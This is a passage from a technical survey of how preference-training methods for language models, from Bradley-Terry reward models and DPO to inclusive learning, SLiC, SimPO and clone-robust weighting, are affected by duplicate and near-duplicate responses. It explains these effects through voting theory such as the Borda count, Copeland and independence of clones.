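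Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, keep a single population but correct the assumption that caused the logit model's error. Their correlated probit model draws each person's rewards for all responses jointly from a multivariate normal distribution, so rewards for "cat" and "feline" can rise and fall together. They also find that pairwise comparisons cannot determine the model, because for any set of average rewards and correlations, infinitely many others predict the same pairwise results. Choices of the best of three determine the model uniquely, up to shifts and changes of scale that do not affect choices.

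The correlated model made modest gains over the logit model in tests on rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films. On the sushi dataset in which everyone ranked every item, the correlated model, trained on choices from sets of three, correctly predicted 68% of held-out comparisons, and the logit model 66%. On most of the other datasets the two were about equal. They differ more clearly when used to choose the two kinds of sushi that would best serve the whole population. The logit model picks fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people, while the correlated model picks tuna and sea urchin.

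Exact duplicates are a problem for this method too. The guarantee that the model can be learned from a limited amount of data assumes that, for any three options, every order has at least some minimum probability $\gamma$. Clones break this assumption by definition, since nobody ranks another option between them. For near-copies, $\gamma$ is tiny, and the amount of data the guarantee requires grows with $1/\gamma^{24}$, so the guarantee is weakest for the lists that caused the problem in 2023. This requirement is an upper bound, and the method may need much less data in practice.

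The more recent *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates real disagreement, based on lasting differences between people, from cases where a forced choice hides something other than a preference. For example, an annotator who has to choose between two paraphrases may pick at random, and a record of the choice alone doesn't show whether they did so or had a firm opinion about the wording.

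## The 2023 finding that some methods fail even on pairs

Showing annotators two responses at a time protects ordinary reward learning and DPO from the reversal that longer lists can cause, but Xu and colleagues found that it does not protect inclusive learning or sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). These two methods measure how good a response is by the probability that the language model itself gives it. If an unpopular answer can be worded in many more ways than a popular one, and each wording counts as a separate response, both methods can produce a model that nearly always gives the unpopular answer.

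### Probability as reward

Inclusive learning began as an objection to the usual goal of preference training. In *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2022) proved that if developers score a model by how often annotators prefer its responses, some model that gives only one response to each prompt will do at least as well as any other. A writer who samples a few dozen drafts from such a model to keep the best one gains nothing, because the drafts are all the same. The researchers instead wanted a model that gives each response as often as people would choose it.

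Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, turned this aim into a training method. It has no separate reward model, and a response's reward is simply the logarithm of its probability, $r(y) = \ln \pi(y)$. In the logit formula the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the predicted chance that an annotator picks $y$ from a list is the probability of $y$ divided by the total probability of everything on the list. Training minimises

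$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IL}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(\mathcal{Y},\,y)} \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \pi(y')} \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is small when the model's probabilities predict the annotators' choices well. The second is the usual penalty for diverging from the base model.

Inclusive learning worked in its first test, which had only two possible responses. Two thirds of the simulated population preferred the first, but the base model wrote it 77% of the time. Inclusive learning reduced this to two thirds. Standard training failed at every penalty strength, because its reward pushes the popular response above 77% and a strong penalty can only keep it at 77%. However, each response had just one wording, so the test could not reveal a problem with duplicates. Three of the method's four inventors later co-wrote the paper that found such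 a problem.

SLiC uses the same measure of quality with a different loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human feedback as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It requires the preferred response to be at least $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as the rejected one, where $\delta$ is a margin that the developer chooses, and adds to the loss when the model falls short:

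$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}}(\pi) = \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \max\left(0,\; \delta - \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}\right) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Xu and colleagues analysed this version. Instead of the KL penalty, the original has a term that keeps a reference text probable, which serves much the same purpose.

### How wordings add up

Suppose that 60% of people prefer one answer, which has ten wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has $M$. Nobody cares about the wording. Whenever an annotator sees one wording of each answer, the popular one therefore wins 60% of the time. To match this, inclusive learning must make each popular wording 3/2 times as probable as each unpopular one. If $q$ is the total probability of the popular answer, its wordings get $q/10$ each and the others get $(1-q)/M$ each, so

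$$\frac{q/10}{(1-q)/M} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} = \frac{3}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{15}{15+M}.$$

With $M = 10$, the popular answer appears 60% of the time, as intended. With $M = 100$ it appears about 13% of the time, and as $M$ grows its share tends to zero. The paper's simulations show the same decline, although they start from a base model that gives the popular answer 80% of the time. A larger majority only delays the decline. An answer that 90% of people prefer still appears less often than the other answer if the other has more than nine times as many wordings.

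SLiC doesn't try to match the 60-40 split, but it has the same weakness. Let $u$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a popular and an unpopular wording. As long as $u$ is between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the average loss on a mixed pair is

$$0.6\,(\delta - u) + 0.4\,(\delta + u) = \delta - 0.2u,$$

which falls as $u$ rises. Beyond $\delta$ the majority's choices add no more loss, while the minority's add more and more, so the best value is $u = \delta$. Each popular wording ends up $e^{\delta}$ times as probable as each unpopular one, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. With $\delta = 1$, the margin that Zhao and colleagues used, and no penalty for leaving the base model, the popular answer's share is about $27/(27+M)$:

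| Wordings of the unpopular answer | Popular answer's share, inclusive learning | Popular answer's share, SLiC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Duplicates help the answer they repeat here, whereas on long lists they split its vote. Luce's IIA causes both errors. Inclusive learning learns correctly from pairs, but a language model that writes a response is in effect choosing from a list of everything it could write. Luce's IIA requires the 3:2 ratio between single wordings to hold on that list too. But people who chose from a list of ten popular and 100 unpopular wordings would split 60-40 between the answers, so each popular wording would get 6% of the choices and each unpopular one 0.4%, a ratio of 15:1 rather than 3:2.

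Xu and colleagues state the failure as two propositions, one for each method. Both assume that each person values only one kind of response, and that the base model and the trained model each give the same probability to every response of one kind. The number of popular responses is fixed. Under these conditions, the popular kind's share of the output tends to zero as the number of unpopular responses grows, with a probability that approaches one as the dataset grows. The result for inclusive learning covers lists of any length from two upwards, and the result for SLiC covers pairs. (The printed proof for SLiC has a ratio upside down, but the conclusion still holds once it is corrected.)

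The penalty for diverging from the base model cannot prevent this because it is bounded. If the base model gives the unpopular answer 20% of the time, the penalty for always giving it is at most $\beta \ln 5$, or about $1.6\beta$. If the model stays at 20%, its loss keeps growing with $M$, because each unpopular wording becomes so improbable that every annotator who chose one adds roughly $\ln M$ to the loss.

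The assumption of equal probabilities is the least realistic one, since real models strongly favour some phrasings. The loss does push models towards equal probabilities, though, because annotators who don't care about wording choose evenly between two versions of the same answer, and a model can match those choices only by making the versions equally probable. Experiments would be needed to show how far a real network generalises this pattern from the few wordings in its training data to the many that aren't there.

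### Why long answers might gain

Xu and colleagues infer that inclusive learning and SLiC would make real language models too wordy. They imagine a prompt that could be answered with either of two ideas, one that takes about ten words to express and one that takes about a thousand. The number of ways to word an idea grows quickly with its length, so the long idea has far more wordings. The model would then tend to express the long idea even if 60% of people preferred the short one.

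Even if only one word in ten can change, and each of those has a single synonym, the short answer has two wordings and the long one has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Under the formula above, the short answer would almost never appear.

This argument is not based on measurements. The simulations have no response lengths, and Xu and colleagues did not train a real language model with either method. Zhao and colleagues did measure length when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries averaged 24 words before SLiC and 38 to 41 afterwards, depending on the version. In a version trained directly on human comparisons, summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspected the cause was the many summaries by other models in that data.

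The growth fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because standard RLHF had also lengthened summaries on the same task, from about 25 words to 33 in the comparison model. Annotators may have just liked fuller summaries. A proper test would vary the number of equivalent wordings while keeping length fixed.

### The base model's share

Standard training on pairs avoids this failure, but it does not make duplicates irrelevant to the output. By the earlier formula for the best model, if all the wordings of an answer $A$ have the same reward $r_A$, their probabilities add up to

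$$\pi^{*}(A) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(A)\; e^{\,r_A/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(A)$ is the total probability that the base model gives to all of them. Under inclusive learning without a penalty, the corresponding total is proportional to the number of wordings. Standard training replaces that number with the base model's total. If the base model gives an answer 20% of the time, it makes no difference whether ten wordings share that 20% or a thousand do. DPO has the same protection because its reward depends on the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. When an answer has more wordings, both probabilities fall together and the ratio stays the same.

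But if extra wordings give an answer extra probability in the base model, the trained model keeps it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base model and tilting it by the reward. In the evenly divided pet example, the reward model correctly gives "dog", "cat" and "feline" equal rewards. If the base model writes each word a third of the time, the trained model will still guess a cat two thirds of the time. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that good aggregation in the reward model may not carry over to the language model trained on it.

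The effect can be large enough to override a majority. Suppose that 60% of people prefer an answer that the base model gives only 10% of the time. The correct reward gap is $\ln 1.5$, and with $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives the popular answer one time in seven. With $\beta = 0.1$ the share rises to 86%. A developer who wants the majority's answer to be the more likely one can therefore weaken the penalty until the reward outweighs the base model's bias toward the other answer, here by setting $\beta$ below about 0.18.

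That doesn't help a developer who wants the output to match the 60-40 split. The right $\beta$ would differ from prompt to prompt, and no $\beta$ would work when the base model already gives the popular answer more than 60% of the time. To match the split, the developer would have to correct for the base model's totals, which requires knowing which responses express the same answer.

### Likelihood-based methods since 2023

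Removing the base model's influence entirely caused a more basic problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, objected that the KL penalty passes on the base model's biases. They replaced it with a term that rewards variety, so that the best model has $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which is also the target of inclusive learning.

The method produced unnatural text when applied directly. The researchers measured perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for text that a language model predicts poorly. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The gap was much smaller with the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.2 compared with 5.5.

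Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the number of possible responses, most of which are meaningless. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. If all the meaningless ones had the same reward, a single sensible response would need a reward about 216 higher to be as probable as all of them together. A reward only 4.6 higher is enough to win 99% of head-to-head comparisons. This is the same $15/(15+M)$ problem, with meaningless responses in place of the unpopular answer.

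Their remedy is to penalise meaningless responses heavily and aim for $e^{r(y)}$ only among the meaningful ones. By their measure, this brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did. The remedy does not address duplicates, because every meaningful wording still gets its own share of the probability. The measure cannot detect duplication either, because it compares the trained model with a target that counts each wording separately.

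Inclusive learning and SLiC themselves do not seem to be in wide use. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, still describes SLiC, but there is little public sign that developers rely on either method today. The idea of using likelihood as reward has lasted longer. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a method of that name which uses no base model during preference training and takes as its reward the average log-probability per token, times a constant:

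$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \ln \pi(y),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. *MDPO* (2025) calls it one of the most popular preference methods, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches it, with the warning that without the division by length the model prefers long responses.

Experiments support that warning. When the SimPO researchers removed the division by length, reward rose strongly with length and the model tended to write longer responses. This is the closest thing to a test of the 2023 prediction about length, and the result went in the predicted direction. It does not show that the number of wordings was responsible, because length also affects a response's total log-probability in other ways.

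Dividing by length also changes the effect of duplicates. Suppose an answer allows $c$ equally good choices at each token, so it has $c^{|y|}$ equally probable wordings. The average log-probability of each wording is then $-\ln c$ plus a term that shrinks with length. The advantage therefore goes to answers that allow more choices per token, and no longer to answers that are merely long. With $\beta = 2.5$, the value in the guide's sample code, and ignoring a margin that SimPO adds, an answer that 60% of people prefer still loses if responses are long and the other answer allows about 18% more choices per token.

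Restoring the base model would cancel this difference, as it does in DPO, but developers have little incentive to restore it. *SimPER* (2025), which presents a later method in the same family, reports that adding a base model usually lowered its scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Most questions in those benchmarks have a correct answer, so the scores are weak evidence of what happens when people disagree.

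## Pairwise reward models as Borda counts, from 2023

Ordinary pairwise reward learning avoids both failures described so far, but duplicates can still change which response ranks highest. A response's reward depends on how it compares with the others in the candidate set, so an extra copy of one response changes what every response is compared against.

### Ranking by average win rate

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. They were studying hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. An obvious example is the annotator's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's choices without names. The theorem assumes unlimited data and that training can set each response's score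 independently.

The proof is short. Fix a prompt, and suppose that both responses in each pair come independently from the same sampling distribution, which gives response $z$ a share $\mu(z)$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the proportion of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a half for ties. The Borda count of $y$ is its average win rate,

$$W(y) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, P(y \succ z).$$

Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ is the win rate that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for $y$ against $z$. With unlimited data, training minimises

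$$-\sum_{y,z} \mu(y)\,\mu(z)\, P(y \succ z)\, \ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. Working it out and dividing by $\mu(y)$ gives

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = W(y).$$

The fitted scores therefore make each response's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. The predicted rate for a response $y$ is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$. Because $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

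If a response wins every comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, and they show that the rewards still rank responses by Borda count when every response is equally likely to appear in a pair. The result also holds for DPO under the same ideal conditions. Halpern and colleagues point out that the responses whose probability rises most relative to the base model have the highest Borda counts.

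The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and real wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Lester Ford did so in 1957, and two later authors restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, in which case the fitted scores are correct. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the version above in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to annotators who disagree and drew from it a warning about voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats the link as background and notes that a Borda-like rule can fail to select a Condorcet winner.

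A small simulation in the 2023 paper illustrates the theorem. Responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone values a response below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people value a response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average value of a response therefore still equals its number, so 0.9 has a higher average value than 0.79. But 0.9 wins only half of its comparisons, while 0.79 wins about 89%. The trained model's scores followed the win rates.

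Real training departs from the theorem in two ways. First, developers may not pair responses at random. If strong responses are mostly compared with other strong ones, win rates are averaged over different opponents for different responses, and the rewards no longer follow a single Borda count. Second, a real reward model is one network that scores every response, so it can't set each score freely, and its rewards may not follow the Borda count even if pairing is random. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which a true Borda count never does.

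### An exact copy

Suppose 100 annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A | B | C |
| 27 | A | C | B |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

Response A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 55 to 45, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 68 to 32. The next table gives each response's average win rate against the others, before and after adding exact copies. When annotators compare a response with its copy, they pick either one with equal probability.

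| Response | A, B and C only | With a copy of C | With copies of C and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.540 | 0.587 | 0.565 |
| C | 0.385 | 0.423 | 0.398 |

With three responses, A leads. Adding one copy of C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind. This happens because B does better than A against C, and the copy makes that comparison count twice. C itself stays third.

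A's fitted reward is 0.095 higher than B's before the copy is added and 0.062 lower afterward. If the base model writes A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes A about 2.6 times as often as B before the copy is added, and B about 1.9 times as often as A afterward.

The last column shows that a copy can also hurt the original response. When B has a copy too, A regains the lead, because A beats the new copy 60% of the time and B only ties with it. Under the Borda count, adding an exact copy of a response raises its score relative to rivals it beats head to head and lowers its score relative to rivals that beat it. Under plurality, a copy can only split the original's votes.

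### A slightly worse copy

Adding a copy of an answer helps that answer more when everyone agrees which version is better, as the earlier example of B and B′ showed. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case in which $a$ beats $b$ by 62 votes to 38. After adding $b_2$, which every voter ranks just below $b$, the Borda count gives $b$ 138 points and $a$ 124. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these ballots predicts that $b$ will win 55% of comparisons with $a$, but it actually wins 38%.

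The example first appeared in *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), by some of the same researchers, which also proves that enough copies can overturn any two-way defeat as long as at least one voter prefers the loser. The number needed is easy to work out. Suppose $k$ of $n$ voters prefer $b$, and everyone ranks $q$ copies below it. Then $a$ scores $(n-k)(q+1)$ points and $b$ scores $k + nq$, so $b$ wins when

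$$k\,(q+2) > n.$$

One copy is enough for an answer to win if more than a third of people prefer it. An answer with 10% support needs nine copies, and one with 1% support needs 99. Nominating 99 candidates in an election would be difficult, but a language model can write 99 clumsier versions of an answer in seconds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues published an example of this in 2023 without remarking on it. They used it to show that training can miss the response with the highest average value even when a majority prefers it to each alternative. In the example, 60% of annotators rank the responses $a, b, c$, 30% rank them $b, c, a$, and 10% rank them $c, b, a$. The Borda count puts $b$ first. No annotator ranks $a$ between $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ are clones by Tideman's definition. If $c$ is removed, $a$ beats $b$ by 60 to 40.

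Worse copies of an answer seem likely in practice. Annotators who are divided on a political question can still agree almost unanimously that an answer reads better without a misplaced sentence. A copy with that sentence then loses nearly every comparison with the original, which raises the original's average win rate even though those wins don't measure agreement with its political position.

### The sampling distribution as a hidden weight

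The share $\mu(z)$ in the Borda count is a weight on the comparison with $z$. In the example with A, B and C, let $c$ be the proportion of sampled responses that say C. Then

$$W(A) - W(B) = 0.1\,(1-c) - 0.13\,c = 0.1 - 0.23\,c,$$

so A leads as long as $c$ is below about 43%. With three responses sampled equally often, $c$ is a third. The copy raised it to a half. A single wording of C that the base model wrote half the time would have had exactly the same effect.

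Deleting repeated text is therefore not a reliable fix. Suppose the base model writes A and B 35% of the time each, always in the same words, and C 30% of the time in ten different wordings. If developers sample pairs directly from the model, A leads. If they first remove exact repeats and then sample the remaining texts equally, ten of the 12 texts are versions of C, and B leads. Removing repeats weights each answer by its number of wordings instead of how often the base model writes it, and neither weighting has much to do with what annotators want.

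Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this weight in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They work mainly with Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the average win rate as the reward. They prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a Condorcet winner gets the largest boost. For any number of responses above two, they also construct win rates with a consistent majority order where changing only the sampling distribution can move the best response anywhere from first to second-to-last.

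Sampling can't reorder the responses if preferences have a property that Chen and colleagues call strong transitivity. Under this property, when majorities rank $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, $x$ beats $z$ at least as often as $x$ beats $y$ and at least as often as $y$ beats $z$. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high however the opponents are weighted. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, so exact copies would be harmless if annotators behaved as the model assumes.

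Both examples above violate strong transitivity. In one, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 68% of the time, but A beats C only 55% of the time. In the other, from Berker and colleagues, $a$ beats $b$ 62% of the time and $b$ beats $b_2$ every time, but $a$ beats $b_2$ only 62% of the time. Clones easily cause such violations. If a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ has the same win rate against every clone of $b$, so strong transitivity fails when annotators agree more about which clone is better than about whether $a$ is better than $b$, and the misplaced sentence is enough to produce that agreement.

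Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, there is a sampling distribution under which it gets the highest probability. For example, if the winner makes up nearly all of the samples, its average win rate is about a half because it is mostly compared with itself, while every other response averages less than a half because it is mostly compared with the winner. Since nobody knows the winner in advance, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from earlier comparisons, but they leave the method to future work.

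The weight also shifts during training if developers sample each new round of responses from the latest model. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When C dominates the output, most comparisons involve C, and B gains because it beats C. Once B dominates, A gains for the same reason, and the cycle continues. Chen and colleagues prove that these oscillations can continue indefinitely when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model. With strongly transitive preferences, the same settings can instead drive the model towards a single response. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour for DPO.

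### Taking the majority's choice first

Some developers collect several opinions on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the proportion of other responses that it beats by majority, and the Copeland rule ranks responses by that proportion.

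This protects against duplicates whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Copies of another response don't matter, because the Condorcet winner beats them too. If the winner has copies, one of its versions still comes first, since each beats everything else. A therefore wins with or without the copy of C, and $a$ wins with or without $b_2$.

The protection disappears when majorities form a cycle, which is why the Copeland rule failed Tideman's test. In the 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three tie with one win each. If the language model happens to repeat one response exactly, the response that beats it gains a second win and comes first alone. A copy of C makes B the winner, a copy of A makes C the winner, and a copy of B makes A the winner.

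Small panels give much less protection than the theory suggests, because a panel of a few people often disagrees with the majority of the population. Suppose a fresh random panel judges each pair in the A, B and C example. With panels of three, A beats B about 65% of the time and C 57% of the time, while B beats C 76% of the time. Adding a copy of C still puts B ahead, as it does with panels of five, seven, nine or 11. The smallest odd-sized panel that keeps A ahead has 13 people, and few developers are likely to pay for that many opinions on every comparison.

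A developer with good estimates of the win rates doesn't need panels. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Copeland ranking can be computed directly from the proportion of people who prefer each response in each pair. They also prove that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count can be computed from those proportions, which rules out plurality. The drawback of the Copeland rule is that it treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%, which some developers would regret when a large minority strongly objects.

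### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy of their own, distributional preference learning, but they designed it to detect disagreement and did not discuss clones. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, where an ordinary one predicts a single number. In the simpler version, each response gets a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted win rate is the chance that a random draw from one bell curve exceeds a draw from the other:

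$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(y) - m(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads the probability over ten possible scores. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about the response, or that they are judging it by different standards.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel the data so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied, then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B. The method detected the hidden standard, since the measured share of variation explained by the visible text was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

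They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25% of the prompts. The ten-score version did so for 32% when it ranked responses by their mean scores, but for 13% when it ranked them by the lowest 1% of their predicted scores. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

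The effect on clones is mixed. In the example with 62 and 38 voters, the bell-curve version can match all three real win rates arbitrarily closely by giving $a$ a wide spread and $b$ and $b_2$ narrow ones. $a$ then has the highest mean, so the copy does no harm when answers are ranked by mean. But ranking by the lowest 1% of scores puts $a$ last because of its wide spread. The cautious setting that reduced jailbreaks would therefore favour the answer that 38% of voters prefer.

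The method also doesn't guarantee in general that duplicates leave the means unaffected. In the bell-curve version, the response with the higher mean always has a predicted win rate above one half, so no choice of means and spreads can reproduce a majority cycle. When there is a cycle, the fit must get at least one comparison wrong, and enough copies of one response will cause an error in a comparison that doesn't involve that response. The method gives developers useful information about disagreement, but its loss still depends on the number of duplicates.

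### From a false model of choice to a property of the rule

Xu and colleagues put the blame for their 2023 results on Luce's IIA. In the following year, Conitzer and colleagues asked which ideas from voting theory matter most for preference training, and the first they discussed was independence of clones. Chatbot responses, they observed, may often be near-copies of one another, and they wrote that the Borda count "badly violates" the property. (They also proposed ways to put an explicit voting rule into training.)

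In a 2025 footnote, Berker and colleagues connected the two explanations by observing that a rule with independence of clones would also have prevented the failure that Xu and colleagues found. This holds in the 2023 paper's three-response example if annotators give full rankings. Suppose the 60% who like $y_1$ and $y_2$ rank $y_3$ last. The alternative vote then eliminates either $y_1$ or $y_2$, transfers its votes to the other, and elects that response by 60 to 40.

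But Xu and colleagues were studying annotators who only name a favourite. Shares of 30%, 30% and 40% would also arise if everyone who chose $y_1$ or $y_2$ ranked $y_3$ second. Then $y_3$ would beat each of the others by 70 to 30 and deserve to win. The two populations can't be distinguished from those shares alone, whatever the voting rule. An aggregation rule that ignores clones therefore only helps if the clones can be identified from the data, so annotators have to compare pairs or rank more than one response.

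Correcting the model of choice isn't enough either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. In the example with A, B and C, the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B and 17 to 8 for B over C, so A should beat C 76% of the time. The real figure is 55%, so the model describes the annotators incorrectly. But even if a developer replaced the model with the exact ranking that each of the 100 people holds, and then ranked responses by average win rate, the copy of C would still put B ahead. The win rates in the table came straight from the ballots and didn't depend on any model of choice.

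The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, but neither covers every case. Luce's IIA explains why a standard reward model incorrectly models choices from a list, and why its designers could believe that duplicates were harmless. Independence of clones explains why pairwise training can still go wrong when the win rates are known exactly. It is also the more useful test for a developer, who doesn't need to know how people make choices to add a paraphrase to the candidate set and check whether the winner changes.

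It protects only against exact clones, which are rare in text. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang therefore studied approximate clones instead in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), and proved that regularised pairwise training is not robust to them.

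## Weighting responses by how distinct they are, 2025

A developer can make exact copies harmless by pooling the comparisons of identical texts, but changing one adjective defeats this. If the developer also pools similar texts, two somewhat different responses can share an entry, and a copy of one then pulls the entry's average win rate towards that response's own rate. Procaccia and colleagues therefore left the candidate set unchanged and adjusted how much each response counts in the fit.

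### From exact copies to close ones

Tideman defined clones by how voters rank them, whereas *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* defines them by their content. Each response is a point in space, typically its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Suppose that a training method learns rewards $r$ from a candidate set $\mathcal{M}$, and rewards $r'$ after someone adds a response $x'$. The method is robust to approximate clones if for every $\mathcal{M}$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

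1. the two near-copies get nearly equal rewards: $|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta$;
2. existing rewards barely move: $|r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta$ for every $y$ in $\mathcal{M}$.

The definition applies only when the data show the true win rates. When data are sparse, extra comparisons add information about what people like, so the rewards should change with them.

This requirement is stronger than independence of clones, which protects only the identity of the winner. But unlike independence of clones, it does not cover two responses that every annotator ranks side by side if their texts are far apart. It also requires only stability, so a method that gave every response a reward of zero would satisfy it.

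### Why the standard fit fails

The standard fit here is the Bradley-Terry fit to pairs, plus a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ that keeps rewards finite. It does give near-copies nearly equal rewards, since they have nearly the same win rate against everything else. The trouble is that existing rewards move. The paper proves this with three types of annotator, who value three responses as follows:

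| Annotators | Reward of $a$ | Reward of $b$ | Reward of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
| 30% | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| 30% | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Each annotator chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, the average win rates are 0.53 for $a$, 0.50 for $b$ and 0.47 for $c$. Adding an exact copy of $c$ changes them to 0.51, 0.53 and 0.48, so $b$ overtakes $a$.

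With a very weak penalty, $a$'s reward is 0.12 above $b$'s before the copy is added and 0.10 below it afterwards. The gap changes by 0.22, so at least one of the two rewards moves by more than 0.1. The copy is already at distance zero and cannot be brought closer, so no $\varepsilon$ works for a tolerance of 0.1.

### The weighted fit

The repair starts with a reference space $\mathcal{S}$, meant to contain every possible response. Each sampled response $y$ has a Voronoi cell, the region of $\mathcal{S}$ that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other sampled response. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of $\mathcal{S}$ in that cell, with ties split evenly, so a response in a crowded neighbourhood gets less weight than an isolated one. The weights add up to one.

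Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{x,\,y \in \mathcal{M}} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{M}} w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the standard fit with a rescaled penalty.

The paper illustrates the weights on a square with sides of length one, with responses at three of its corners. The response at (1, 0) owns the quarter of the square nearest to it, and the other two divide the rest equally. Then a near-copy of the response at (1, 1) appears at (0.9, 1):

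| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The original and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.420, not much more than the original had alone. Under equal weights, adding the near-copy would have raised the share from a third to a half.

The derivation for the standard fit carries over and gives an equation for every response:

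$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,P(x \succ y) \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big).$$

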